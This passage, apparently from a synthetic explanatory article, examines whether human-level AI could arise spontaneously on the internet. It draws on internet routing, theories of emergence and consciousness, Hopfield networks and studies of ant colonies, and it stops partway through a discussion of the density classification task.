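# Could strong AI emerge spontaneously on the internet?

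## The question and the argument against spontaneous emergence

The spontaneous emergence of strong AI on the internet is a hypothetical event in which a human-level general intelligence appears on the network without anyone having designed it. Computer scientists and science writers have discussed the possibility since at least the early 1990s. It differs from ordinary AI research, in which a laboratory decides to build a capable system and trains it on machines it controls. The main argument against such an event is that an intelligence needs a stable computing system, and the internet's machines and links keep changing.

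### The internet as a computing system

The internet is a distributed system, a set of separate computers that coordinate only by sending one another messages. *The myth of the decentralised internet*, an article on internet governance, points out that it consists of tens of thousands of individual networks. Phone companies, universities, cloud providers and governments run them. A computer sends data by cutting it into packets, small blocks that each carry a destination address. The packets travel separately, and some arrive late, out of order or not at all, so the computers at the two ends have to reorder them and resend what is missing.

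Engineers chose this division of labour on purpose. *Architectural Principles of the Internet* (Carpenter, 1996), written for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the network's technical design, explains the reasoning. Information about a connection between two computers should be stored on those computers, so that it is lost only if one of them breaks. The network between them should store as little as possible. Any information it has to store, mainly the routes that packets follow, must be "self-healing", meaning that automatic procedures rebuild it when the network's layout changes.

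Routers, the machines that forward packets, choose routes by a procedure called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which Huston (2026) describes in *BGP in 2025*. A router receives a message from a neighbouring router that a block of addresses is reachable along some path, and compares this path with those its other neighbours have sent. If the new path is better, the router stores it and passes it on to all its neighbours, giving itself as the next step. If a neighbour later withdraws a path that is in use, the router switches to the best alternative in its memory, or sends out its own withdrawal if it has none. No router holds a map of the whole internet. There is no official routing table, and tables taken from different places differ by about 50,000 entries out of roughly a million.

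Nobody owns the internet as a whole, and it has no central controller or shared clock. Each computer keeps its own time, and clocks drift. Computers can correct their clocks against one another, but only approximately, because messages take a varying and unknown time to arrive. No machine can therefore record the state of the entire system at a single instant, because the first reports are out of date before the last ones arrive.

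The parts also come and go while the system runs, which engineers call churn. In *A Day in the Life of BGP*, Huston (2025) logged nearly a million route updates arriving at a single router at the edge of the network on an ordinary Thursday, 8 May 2025. About 76,900 networks were using IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. During the day, 83 of them vanished and 62 new ones appeared. The phones and laptops inside these networks switch on and off far more often, mostly without changing the routing tables.

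Still, most routes are stable. About 80 per cent of the IPv4 routes in Huston's log had no update that day, and a small number of networks produced most of the updates. APNIC's *BGP updates in 2025* (2026), from the body that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports similar stability over a longer period. Between 30,000 and 80,000 IPv4 address blocks have unstable routes on a given day, but an unstable route settles in under a minute on average, and the network is "generally highly stable". The internet has no controller, but its links are concentrated in a core. In Huston's data, the ten best-connected networks accounted for 82 per cent of all links between IPv4 networks.

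A network like this is loosely coupled. Its parts work mostly on their own, and the messages between them are infrequent, slow or irregular compared with the processing within each part.

### Strong AI, emergence and spontaneity

The term "strong AI" has two quite different meanings. Searle (1980), a philosopher, used it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He used "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. He rejected the strong claim with a thought experiment. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to others. His written answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle argued that if a man can carry out the program without understanding, then carrying out the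 program cannot be enough for understanding.

The newer meaning concerns ability alone, and is close to what researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general ability into ten faculties, including perception, reasoning, learning and memory. They propose to test a system on each faculty and compare its scores with those of a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They focus on what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. They also want to test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules.

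Both choices make the question about the internet easier to handle, because a scattered collection of machines could in principle take the same tests as a single AI model, and nobody would first have to settle whether the collection understands anything. Below, "strong AI" means an artificial system with general, human-level ability. Searle's sense of the term is written out as "a machine that really has a mind."

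Emergence is harder to define. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* entry describes an emergent property as a novel property that a system gains at a certain level of complexity and that is distinct from the properties of its parts. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) also require that the property allow a new, shorter description of the system that still predicts what it will do. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and mass to predict how it flows without tracking individual molecules.

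Krakauer and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of emergence. In physics and chemistry, complex behaviour can arise from many simple parts that follow simple rules, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. The abilities of brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" because they depend on structure taken in from a complicated environment. An intelligence on the internet would have to be of the knowledge-in kind, since nobody thinks that connecting more computers would by itself produce a grasp of medicine or contract law. Some process on the network, such as learning or natural selection, would have to take in that structure.

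The remaining term is "spontaneous". Here, an ability emerges spontaneously if nobody designed or trained the whole system to have it, however carefully people designed the parts. A stricter definition, under which nobody could have designed the parts either, would exclude everything on the internet, because people designed the chips, cables and protocols. Under the weaker definition, the internet's ability to find routes is not spontaneous. Nobody drew up the set of routes in use this morning, but engineers designed the ability to find them when they wrote BGP so that thousands of routers could work out routes together. An intelligence would count as spontaneous only if nobody was aiming for the whole system to have general ability.

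### Three readings of the question

Someone who asks whether strong AI could arise on the internet may mean any of three events, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

The network itself might become a mind, with computers acting roughly like neurons in a brain and the links between them contributing to the thinking. The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the computer scientist Danny Hillis have both discussed this version. It is also where people most often slip from discussing ability to discussing consciousness, and so from the newer sense of strong AI to Searle's.

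A second possibility is that intelligent software evolves on the network. Programs that copy themselves with small errors would compete for memory and processor time, and over many generations some might become capable. The intelligence would belong to these programs, not to the internet they run on. A successful program might spread over many machines or fit on one.

The last reading starts with AI agents that companies have already built and trained to pursue tasks on their own. Large numbers of these agents now work over the network and exchange requests and results. Together they might have more general abilities than any one of them, which some researchers call patchwork AGI. Nobody would have designed the collective, although people would have carefully designed each agent in it.

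### Early statements of the idea

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave an early and much-repeated version of the idea. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology might produce superhuman intelligence in several ways, one of which was that large computer networks might "wake up". He included the networks' human users, so the resulting entity would already have human intelligence among its parts.

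Later in the 1990s, network computing became fashionable. The idea was that small programs would travel the web and run wherever someone needed them, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought this could become the basis of a worldwide brain. In *When the Net Becomes Conscious* (2009), he guessed that humanlike consciousness would not evolve spontaneously from the net, but that someone could engineer it by building a "central cognition engine" on a server farm. The engine would read much of what is online and post material of its own. Goertzel was answering a journalist's question about consciousness, so his guess does not directly apply to whether AI with humanlike ability could emerge spontaneously.

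*Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web* (2001), an essay published on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, considered ability but not consciousness. It presented the internet as the best current model of the brain. Neither has a master processor, and both consist of richly connected, unreliable parts that exchange simple signals. Neurons misfire and die, and computers crash or get switched off. The essay was cautious about timing, and the development it described was hardly spontaneous, since companies and volunteers would supply the software and the data. It counted the unreliability of the parts as a similarity to the brain, whereas the argument against emergence treats it as the main obstacle.

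Around the start of 2015, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf asked in Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* whether something like strong AI could emerge from the internet's mass of data, sensors and interacting algorithms. He thought nobody knew, but he wondered whether such an AI might grow so fast that it would stall, "unable to build the virtual connections and structures it needs" for long-term survival.

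### The argument in four premises

The following reconstruction divides the case against spontaneous emergence into numbered steps so that each can be tested separately. It does not quote any one author.

1. An intelligence must keep its memory and its learned organisation over time.
2. Only a concrete, fixed architecture can keep them.
3. The internet has no such architecture, because its parts change, fail and share no clock.
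4. The fault tolerance and synchronisation that could make up for this must be designed.

Therefore strong AI will not arise on the internet by itself.

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working correctly when some of its parts fail. Synchronisation means keeping the timing or stored state of separate machines in step. Together, the first two premises mean that an intelligence needs a fixed architecture, and the third is that the internet lacks one. The fourth is needed because a network of unreliable machines can sometimes be made to behave like one reliable machine. If any of the four is false, the argument fails, although that alone would not show that strong AI *will* arise on the internet, or even that it is likely to.

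The first premise is partly a matter of definition. Burnell and colleagues count learning and memory among their ten faculties, and they expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do. Refuting the premise would require an example of a system that passes tests of learning and memory without retaining anything itself, perhaps by reading everything back from its surroundings each time.

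One system, living or artificial, that keeps its memory or learned organisation while the parts and links that carry it are replaced would be enough to refute premise 2. How easy such a system is to find depends on whether "fixed" refers to the machines, the wiring or the organisation.

Premise 3 is a claim about the actual internet, so measurements could overturn it. They would need to compare how long the relevant parts of the network stay stable with how long an intelligence would need them to. Those parts may be a small fraction of the whole. If the software could run in a few reliable data centres, it would hardly matter that laptops elsewhere connect and disconnect every day.

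There are two ways to attack premise 4. One is to show fault tolerance or synchronisation arising in a natural or simulated system that nobody designed to have it. The other is to accept that these things need designers, but reply that designers have already built them for other reasons. Engineers who build storage that survives broken disks, or routes that repair themselves, are not trying to create a mind. An intelligence that used what they built would depend on design at every point, but it would still be spontaneous in the sense defined above, because nobody would have designed the whole to be intelligent.

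## Whether size and connectivity could make the internet a mind

The simplest argument that the internet could become a mind is based on its size. A brain is intelligent because many simple parts interact in it. The internet also has many interacting parts, perhaps more than a brain, so it may become intelligent too.

Danny Hillis explained the appeal of this idea before the web existed, in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988). He starts from snowflakes and whirlpools, which emerge from simple interactions between water molecules. If thought emerged from neurons in the same way, an engineer could connect enough artificial neurons to reach some critical mass and get a thinking machine without understanding intelligence.

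### Counting the parts

Christof Koch estimated the size of the internet in a 2013 interview with WIRED, which Carvalho (2014) quoted on a mailing list about philosophy and the web. He assumed it contained about 10 billion computers, each with a couple of billion transistors (tiny electronic switches) in its processor. The total is about 2 × 10¹⁹ transistors, which he rounded down to 10¹⁹. The human brain has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses (junctions between neurons), so by this count the internet had about 10,000 times as many transistors as a brain has synapses.

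Other estimates raise or lower the ratio by a factor of ten. Sejnowski (2006), in *When will the Internet become aware of itself?*, puts the number of synapses at only 10¹⁴, while an article on the website Science 2.0 uses an older count of 10¹⁸ transistors. These differences hardly affect the argument, which only requires the number to be large.

A more serious problem is that transistors and synapses do different things. Koch explained in *Can AI Become Conscious?*, published by Communications of the ACM, that a transistor on a standard chip typically receives input from a couple of others and sends output to a couple more. A synapse is itself a connection, and it also stores about a byte of information by Sejnowski's estimate. The count also pools all the world's transistors, although a transistor exchanges signals almost entirely with its neighbours on the same chip and relatively little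 data passes between computers. In the WIRED interview, Koch said that whether the internet is more complex than a brain depends on how integrated it is, and that computers exchange packets with one partner after another, whereas neurons stay connected.

Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, estimated that the neurons of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could together carry about a terabit (10¹² bits) per second and that its synapses could store about 10¹⁵ bits. Both figures were close to the internet's in 2006, and he expected the internet to exceed them by 2015. He also pointed out that long-range wiring in the cortex is very sparse. Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column have about a one in a hundred chance of a direct connection, compared with about one in a million for distant neurons. In *The net is evolving a structure not unlike the human brain*, Sejnowski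 adds that signals in the cortex reach distant areas through hubs, as packets do on the internet.

This partly answers Koch's worry about packets, since most distant neurons aren't directly connected either. But the similarity is in how signals travel, and a postal service also has hubs and few direct long-distance routes.

The internet has since passed Sejnowski's mark for traffic. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), calculates that if one American in 300 is watching online video at a megabit per second, their video alone accounts for a terabit per second. Hillis gave lower figures. He counted only what a person learns in a lifetime, which he guessed was 10⁹ bits, give or take a factor of a hundred, and he thought a machine with human-level performance would need to read its memory at about 10¹¹ bits per second.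 The Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the time with 65,536 processors, could already do that, but it did not begin to think. The internet also showed no general ability of its own when its traffic passed a terabit per second, and the capable AI models that now run on it were trained by laboratories.

A defender of the argument can reply that the threshold is higher, or that the parts need better connections. But without an independent way to determine the threshold or the kind of connections needed, no observation could count against the idea.

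### Kelly's superorganism hypothesis

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, wanted a version of this idea that evidence could refute. His essay *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, from around the time of the 2008 financial crash, proposes that all the world's online computing devices together form a "superorganism" with emergent behaviour of its own. He compares it to a beehive, where each bee feeds and moves about by itself but cannot regulate its own temperature. The colony does that by fanning thousands of wings together.

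Kelly describes four levels of development and makes a prediction for each.

| Level | Kelly's prediction |
|---|---|
| Manufactured superorganism | The network keeps growing, and its power use per kilogram approaches that of a living organism. |
| Autonomous superorganism | Within a decade, traffic shows more stabilising feedback and more patterns that look alike at every scale, and its management becomes more autonomous. |
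| Autonomous and smart | The network learns more languages, answers more questions, handles more money and becomes harder to turn off. |
| Autonomous and conscious | The network develops an active map of itself that helps to control it, and a sense of what is other than itself. |

His hunch was that the network had already passed through the first two levels and was entering the third.

Most of these predictions are testable, but ordinary engineering could also make them come true. Online services handle more languages and more money than they did in 2008, but companies paid programmers to bring that about and would have done so whether or not a superorganism existed. Companies also set out to make Kelly's main examples of smartness, Google's spelling correction and Amazon's guesses about what customers will buy.

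Kelly's test for the fourth level has the same weakness. He suggests finding the map by disturbing it and seeing whether the rest of the network is disturbed too. The internet's routing tables would pass this test, because corrupting them disrupts traffic. Yet they hold little more than the paths that engineers designed BGP to find. Kelly does ask for more than this, including a map that contains a map of itself, but he offers no way to detect the sense of otherness.

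### What adjusts the parts?

Hillis hoped to build an emergent intelligence, but he did not think size would be enough. He complained that the concept of emergence offers no guidance on how to build such a system and no explanation of why it would work. He did believe that even a little understanding could help a lot. For example, physicists had simulated fluids with particles that all move at one speed on a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another like billiard balls. Real molecules behave quite differently, yet the simulation produces realistic whirlpools and turbulence. It works because people who knew a lot about fluids chose which features to keep, such as the conservation of energy. Nobody has a comparable list of features for intelligence that the internet happens to have.

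The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing on Science 2.0, objected more bluntly to Koch that if complexity is all that consciousness takes, ecosystems should be conscious too. The point applies equally to mental ability. A rainforest as a whole cannot do arithmetic, even though it contains a vast number of organisms, many with brains, that interact in intricate ways.

Pigliucci preferred the view of the cosmologist Sean Carroll, who accepted that the internet might have the computational capacity of a brain. But brains went through millions of generations of natural selection, and Carroll saw nothing similar that would be "coaxing the Internet into consciousness".

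Suppose a billion computers jointly answer a medical question and get it wrong. For the network to do better next time, some of its programs or links have to change, and most random changes would do nothing or make it worse. Working out which parts to change to improve the whole system is called the credit assignment problem. The internet's size, which the argument counts in its favour, makes this problem harder, because each part contributes less to the result and there are more parts that might be at fault.

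Known solutions need some measure of success. Gradient training, the usual method for AI models, calculates how a small change to each of a model's internal numbers would affect its errors. Evolution keeps the variants that perform better as wholes, without calculating the effect of each part. Hillis used simulated evolution to produce programs that sort numbers. Each individual's genetic material encoded a pattern of comparisons and exchanges, and individuals that sorted more accurately and efficiently were more likely to survive. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands contained very efficient programs, and Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked. He did not have to design the programs, but he did write the simulation that scored them, and without the scores they would have changed at random instead of getting better at sorting.

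Many parts of the internet also adjust, but for other purposes. Routers change paths to keep packets moving, companies revise their services to keep customers, and search engines give more weight to pages that people find useful. Each process improves some part of the network by that part's own standard. None measures how well the internet as a whole reasons or learns, so none can change the machines responsible when it reasons or learns poorly.

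This obstacle is unrelated to churn and would remain even if a billion computers never crashed and kept perfect time. The four-premise argument is about stability, so it doesn't cover this obstacle.

### Integrated information theory

Koch and Pigliucci were arguing about consciousness, meaning whether it feels like anything to be the internet. Koch separates this from intelligence in his interview with Communications of the ACM. He describes intelligence as a matter of behaviour, such as what a creature does to survive in a new environment, and consciousness as a matter of "being".

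Koch bases his views on integrated information theory (IIT), which he developed with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. They start with features they think every experience has, such as being unified and having definite borders, and try to work out what a physical system would need to have those features.

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2015) illustrate the calculation with three logic gates that feed one another, each either on or off. One is an XOR gate, which turns on only when exactly one of the other two is on. If it is off now, the other two must have been both on or both off a moment ago. Its present state therefore narrows down the system's possible past states and, in a similar way, its possible future states. Working this out for each gate and each combination of gates gives what the theory calls the system's cause–effect structure.

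The next step is to find out whether the system is more than its parts. We divide the gates into two groups, cut the influence of one group on the other, and measure how much the cause–effect structure changes. After doing this for every possible cut, we take the smallest change, which is called Φ (phi). For the three gates, Φ is 1.92. If some cut changes nothing, Φ is zero and the system is only a collection of parts. Φ is zero for any network in which signals run strictly forward from input to output, because the later layers never affect the earlier ones.

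The theory also has a rule that Tononi and Koch call exclusion. The same neuron belongs to many overlapping groups of neurons, each with its own Φ, and according to this rule only the overlapping group with the highest Φ is conscious. Two people in conversation form a system with a Φ above zero, but each brain has a far higher Φ, so there are two minds and no third one made of both. In another of their examples, five small groups of elements interact weakly. Each group has a Φ of 0.19 and the whole has 0.03, so only the five small groups count as conscious. Under the same rule, if some future device linked two brains so closely that the pair had a higher Φ than either brain, a single new mind would replace the two separate ones.

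Under the theory, the number of parts matters little. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and helps control movement. People who lose nearly all of it have slurred speech and an unsteady walk, but they do not report being any less conscious. Tononi and Koch attribute this to the cerebellum's structure of small modules that work largely independently of one another. The internet is also made up largely of parts that work independently.

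Ordinary computers score low on this measure whatever program they run, because Φ is a property of the hardware. Each transistor affects only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer would break up into many tiny groups with a low Φ. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies this even to a computer that simulates a person's neural activity in great detail. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the theory as a strong form of anti-functionalism. Functionalists hold that anything organised to do what a mind does has a mind, whatever it is made of.

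The theory places no such limit on ability. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that a network that only runs forward can in principle reproduce any relation between inputs and outputs, so a system with a Φ of zero could behave exactly like a conscious one.

In an endnote, Tononi and Koch imagine a version of the internet in which each computer counts as a single element. Each computer sends an "on" signal while it is running, and the signals it receives make it more or less likely to be on. They say such a network could in principle have a high Φ, but this is "certainly not the way the Internet works right now". If the elements are transistors instead, they probably don't form a large group even inside one computer, let alone across many.

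Koch had gone further two years earlier in the WIRED interview, where he said that on his version of panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world, "it feels like something to be the internet", and that the feeling would stop if the network went down. His later statements suggest the opposite. In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, he rules out group minds for crowds and countries, and attributes to digital computers only a tiny, fragmented power to affect their own states. In Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* (2024), he predicted that language models would soon do everything people can, probably better, yet "will never be conscious". He makes an exception for neuromorphic hardware, chips with wiring modelled on the brain's.

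The theory is disputed. In 2023, 124 scientists signed a letter calling it pseudoscience, partly because, they said, nobody can test it. Koch told Nautilus that this was "baloney" and pointed to a joint project of 14 laboratories, in which two of three experiments favoured the theory's prediction that consciousness depends on the back of the brain over a rival theory's emphasis on the front. Some clinical evidence comes from sending a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measuring how complex the electrical response is. By 2015 researchers had found high values in every conscious person tested and lower ones in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. All of this evidence concerns brains. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly even for one brain, so the theory's implications for the internet are extrapolated from the way chips are wired.

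### Could a scattered group be conscious?

Schwitzgebel comes close to the opposite conclusion by starting from materialism, the view that everything, including minds, consists of matter. Materialists generally accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who talked and behaved like people would be too, whatever their bodies were like. He imagines two such species. One resembles a squid, with a brain spread over a thousand limbs that can detach, swim away and communicate by light signals. The other looks like a woolly mammoth, but its head contains ten million insects in place of neurons. The animal as a whole appreciates Shakespeare's plays, though no single insect understands anything about them. Anyone who accepts that both species are conscious must also accept that a mind can have gaps between its parts, and that those parts can be animals.

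Schwitzgebel argues that the United States also qualifies. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, for a total of 10¹⁴. The country has about 300 million people with 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in each eye. If other people's actions account for even one three-hundredth of what those cells respond to, that also makes 10¹⁴ connections. The country also uses its information to pursue goals. It responds to attacks, counts its own population and announces its positions to other countries. Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has shown that the United States is conscious or has only challenged materialists to find a criterion that excludes it but still includes rabbits and aliens.

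Under IIT's exclusion rule, it would not be conscious, but Schwitzgebel thinks the rule has unacceptable consequences. A large and complicated enough election could integrate more information than any voter's brain does. At some exact point, one extra postal ballot would then end every voter's consciousness without changing anyone's behaviour.

The philosopher François Kammerer offered a narrower rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Roughly, a group is not conscious if it seems conscious only because some of its members consciously think about the group and need those thoughts to play their part. The insect-headed aliens would still count as conscious, since no insect has any idea of the whole animal. The United States would not count if it depends on soldiers and officials who think about the country as they work.

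Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls this the best defence of such a rule he has met, but he replies with the case of Leo, who processes video from the sea floor for a conscious group. On Wednesday Leo is depressed and keeps working only because he thinks of what the group would lose if he stopped. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs to think of this. On one reading of Kammerer's rule, the group stops seeing that stretch of sea floor on Wednesday and sees it again on Thursday, although Leo processes the video the same way on both days.

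The internet exchanges more than enough information for Schwitzgebel's case, but that case also depends on coordinated action towards goals, and the internet has no equivalent of a government or an army that acts for the whole. Kammerer's rule would do little to exclude the internet, because most people who click on a link are not thinking about the internet.

An objection that the philosopher David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it, is more relevant to ability. The objection is that the United States may owe its complex abilities mostly to the abilities of its people, and only slightly to the way they interact. Schwitzgebel answers that brains may work like this too. A rabbit's visual system might do most of the processing needed to spot a snake and then pass the result to the rest of the animal. That may be a fair defence of group consciousness, but a network that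 includes billions of people can already do whatever those people can do. Evidence for the network's own general ability would therefore have to show it doing something that those people cannot.

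## Whether intelligence needs a fixed architecture

According to premise 2, an intelligence can keep its memory and learned organisation only in a fixed architecture, which could mean fixed machines, fixed wiring or fixed organisation.

An architecture has fixed machines if it always consists of the same physical parts. A processor chip does, because nobody can replace one of its transistors.

With fixed wiring, the links stay the same while the parts at their ends may change. For example, a technician in a data centre can remove a failed server and plug a new one into the same sockets.

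A system with fixed organisation keeps its rules and learned state even when people replace both its parts and the links between them. In internet routing, for example, operators keep installing new routers and cables, but the routers still choose paths by BGP, and a new router learns the current paths from its neighbours.

The internet's machines and wiring change, but its software can outlast the computers that run it. Premise 2 therefore counts against intelligence emerging on the internet only if an intelligence needs its machines or wiring to stay the same.

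### The case for fixed wiring

The best case for the premise comes from the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. It stores memories in the strengths of the links between artificial neurons.

A network of 100 neurons, each with the value +1 or −1 and a link to every other neuron, can store a memory such as a picture of 100 black and white pixels, with one neuron per pixel. To store the picture, we set the strength of the link between each pair of neurons to +1 if the two have the same value in the picture and −1 if they differ. To recall it, we start the network with a damaged copy. Each neuron in turn multiplies every other neuron's value by the strength of the link between them, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total as its new value.

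Suppose 10 of the 100 pixels are wrong. Each neuron then gets about 90 votes for its correct value and about 10 against, so the network repairs the picture. The stored picture is an attractor, a state the network returns to from similar states. We can store several pictures in the same links by adding the strengths each one needs, provided there are far fewer pictures than neurons.

The network comes to rest because each update either lowers a quantity called its energy or leaves it unchanged. This is guaranteed only if every link has the same strength in both directions, which *Models of Innate Neural Attractors and Their Applications for Neural Information Processing* describes as hardly possible in a living nervous system. Even so, neuroscientists have observed attractor-like activity in many species, including in the mammalian cortex, according to *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network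 in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris*.

If someone shuffles the link strengths at random among the pairs of neurons, the picture is lost. The neurons all still work and the set of strengths is unchanged, but each neuron now gets about as many votes for the wrong value as for the right one. In this model, premise 2 seems correct about wiring.

Animals that move around would have trouble storing memories in this way, because a link can only be strengthened if the same two individuals keep meeting. Feinerman and Korman (2017) point out in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* that over time an ant receives signals from practically every other ant in its colony. With a few exceptions, it probably doesn't recognise which of them it is meeting.

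Lasting links also make communication more reliable. *Limits on reliable information flows through stochastic populations* attributes the reliability of brains, whose individual synapses are noisy, largely to stable and redundant wiring. Some ants form such links temporarily. When a colony of rock ants moves to a new nest, only a few scouts know where it is. A scout leads a follower there, and they touch each other frequently on the way. The follower can then lead another ant. This spreads the location reliably, but each trip takes a long time.

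### Memory in numbers

Many living systems nevertheless process information without lasting connections. In *Liquid brains, solid brains*, Solé, Moses and Forrest (2019) distinguish two kinds of network. A solid network, such as a brain, has parts that stay in place and connections that last. In a liquid network, the parts move around and no connection is permanent. Ant colonies, immune systems, some slime moulds and some communities of microbes are liquid networks.

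Piñero and Solé (2018), in *Statistical physics of liquid brains*, compared neural networks with two liquid systems, ant colonies and the immune system. They found attractors in all three, but some attractors in the liquid systems depend on population abundances (how many individuals there are of each type or in each activity) rather than on connection strengths.

The number of ants that use a trail can act as a memory. Suppose ants collect food from two places, A and B, and prefer the trail that more ants have used. In each round, 100 ants set out, and each chooses A with probability a²/(a² + b²), where a and b are the numbers that chose A and B in the previous round. If the first round splits 60 to 40, about 69 ants choose A in the second round, then 83, then 96. The colony would keep favoring A even if different ants set out each round, as long as the trails recorded the earlier numbers.

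The immune system works with many more categories. After an infection, the body keeps extra cells of the types that recognise the germ, so it can respond faster next time. Individual cells die, but others of the same type replace them.

Some liquid systems still have connection strengths, but between types of part rather than between individual parts. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* gives the example of proteins that move around inside a cell and switch genes on or off. A gene adds up the effects of the proteins that act on it and responds once the total passes a threshold, much as a model neuron does. The strength of each effect depends on how well that type of protein binds to the DNA. Shuffling the proteins around the cell doesn't change these strengths, whereas shuffling the links of a Hopfield network erases its memories.

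The nerve net of Hydra, a small freshwater animal, may use a similar scheme. Its neurons release chemical signals that act on any cells with the right receptors. *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris* describes a simplified model of these signals that has two stable states and no synapses.

Counts of how many members a system has of each type, or in each job, usually hold less information than links between members. A Hopfield network of 100 neurons has 4,950 links, each of which can have its own strength, but an insect colony that divides its workers among ten jobs has only ten counts. The immune system can store much more than such a colony because it has so many types of cell.

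An attractor is also not enough to show that a system has learned anything. Ricard Solé made this point himself when he reviewed *What can ecosystems learn?*, which compares ecosystems to neural networks. He wrote that multiple attractors are "inevitable" in such systems, and the authors agreed. The ants in the calculation have two attractors because there are two places with food. In a learning system, experience changes which attractors exist, as it does when we store another picture in a Hopfield network or when the body is exposed to a new germ.

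Some liquid systems also store their memories in fixed surroundings. In *Computing Networks*, Gershenson (2018) describes ant colony optimisation, a method in which simulated ants search for short routes. After each round, the program raises the pheromone value of every path segment on a good route and reduces all the values slightly. These values work much like connection strengths in a neural network. The map that holds them stays fixed as the ants come and go. Real trails are less permanent, and Feinerman and Korman note that a trail disappears if no ant reinforces it.

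A slime mould's memory is in its body. It is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes, and a tube that carries more fluid grows while others shrink. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) explains how this lets it find a short path through a maze. Sending fluid through a tube uses energy in proportion to the tube's length and the square of the flow, and a well-developed tube uses less. The mould settles on an arrangement that keeps total energy use low, so short, well-connected paths survive. The paper credits the solution to the mould and the maze together, because the experimenter's walls rule out most of the paths the mould could otherwise take.

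### Foraging ants

An ant species that makes little use of chemical trails is a better test of whether a colony can coordinate without fixed links. Fernandez-Lopez, Oro and colleagues (2025) studied one such species, *Aphaenogaster senilis*, in *Foraging ants as liquid brains*. CEAB-CSIC, the Spanish institute that ran the study, says in a statement, *Ants, a “liquid brain” where movement diversity and interaction complexity are key* (2025), that this Mediterranean ant communicates mainly through movement and by touching antennae.

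The researchers let ant colonies explore a honeycomb maze two metres square for three hours at a time. *Data from "Foraging Ants as Liquid Brains"* (2025) lists ten trials with food and twelve without. Twelve synchronised cameras recorded the trials at two frames per second, and software then tracked the ants' positions.

The ants moved in two ways. Recruits stayed close to the nest and the food, where they passed on information and collected what others had found. Scouts were less affected by this feedback and could discover food elsewhere. Fernandez-Lopez and colleagues built a model in which an ant, a little like a neuron, becomes active after enough contact with its neighbours. With the two measured kinds of movement, the model reproduced how efficiently the colonies foraged and how their activity spread over time and space, without needing lasting links between particular ants.

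An earlier experiment in the same kind of maze shows how quickly this feedback works. Cristín, Fernández-López and colleagues (2024), in *Spatiotemporal organization of ant foraging from a complex systems perspective*, used two colonies of about 750 ants and supplied twelve pieces of worm at a time. A scout that found food returned to the nest and recruited three to five others. After the first find, the number of ants in the maze and the contacts between them rose five- to tenfold over an average of about 35 minutes.

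Cristín and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with almost the same energy formula as a Hopfield network. Each junction in the maze is +1 if an ant is there and −1 if not, and the link strengths record which junctions tend to be occupied together. The links are between places, so it doesn't matter which ants visit them. Models fitted to colonies that always found food in the same places were quick to find it there but performed badly when it moved. Models fitted to colonies with randomly placed food were slower but more adaptable.

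Some of the memory in this experiment may have been in the maze itself. The researchers did not clean it between trials when the food stayed in the same places, so that the ants' cues would remain, but they wiped it with alcohol between trials when the food was placed randomly.

These experiments show that a colony can coordinate its search while the contacts between its members keep changing, but they cannot show that fixed wiring is entirely unnecessary, because every ant has its own brain. Feinerman and Korman describe individual ants as capable navigators whose brains closely resemble those of solitary insects. When a colony collects food, it is often amplifying what one ant has worked out. Ruling out this individual contribution requires a system whose parts are too simple to work out anything alone.

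### A majority vote among moving agents

Computer scientists use the density classification task to study such systems. Each part starts with a 0 or a 1, and the goal is for all the parts to end up with whichever value was more common at the start. No part has access to the whole population, so the parts have to reach the answer through local exchanges.

The standard version uses a cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells that all update at once by the same rule, using only the values of nearby cells. The obvious rule to try is the majority rule, where each cell adopts the most common value among itself and its neighbours.

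A ring of nine cells with the values 110001100 has five 0s and four 1s, so every cell should become 0. But each cell already matches at least one of its two neighbours, which makes a majority of two out of three, so no cell ever changes. On a flat surface, the result is patches of matching cells, which the University of New Mexico's *What is a liquid brain?* (2019) compares to a spotted cow.

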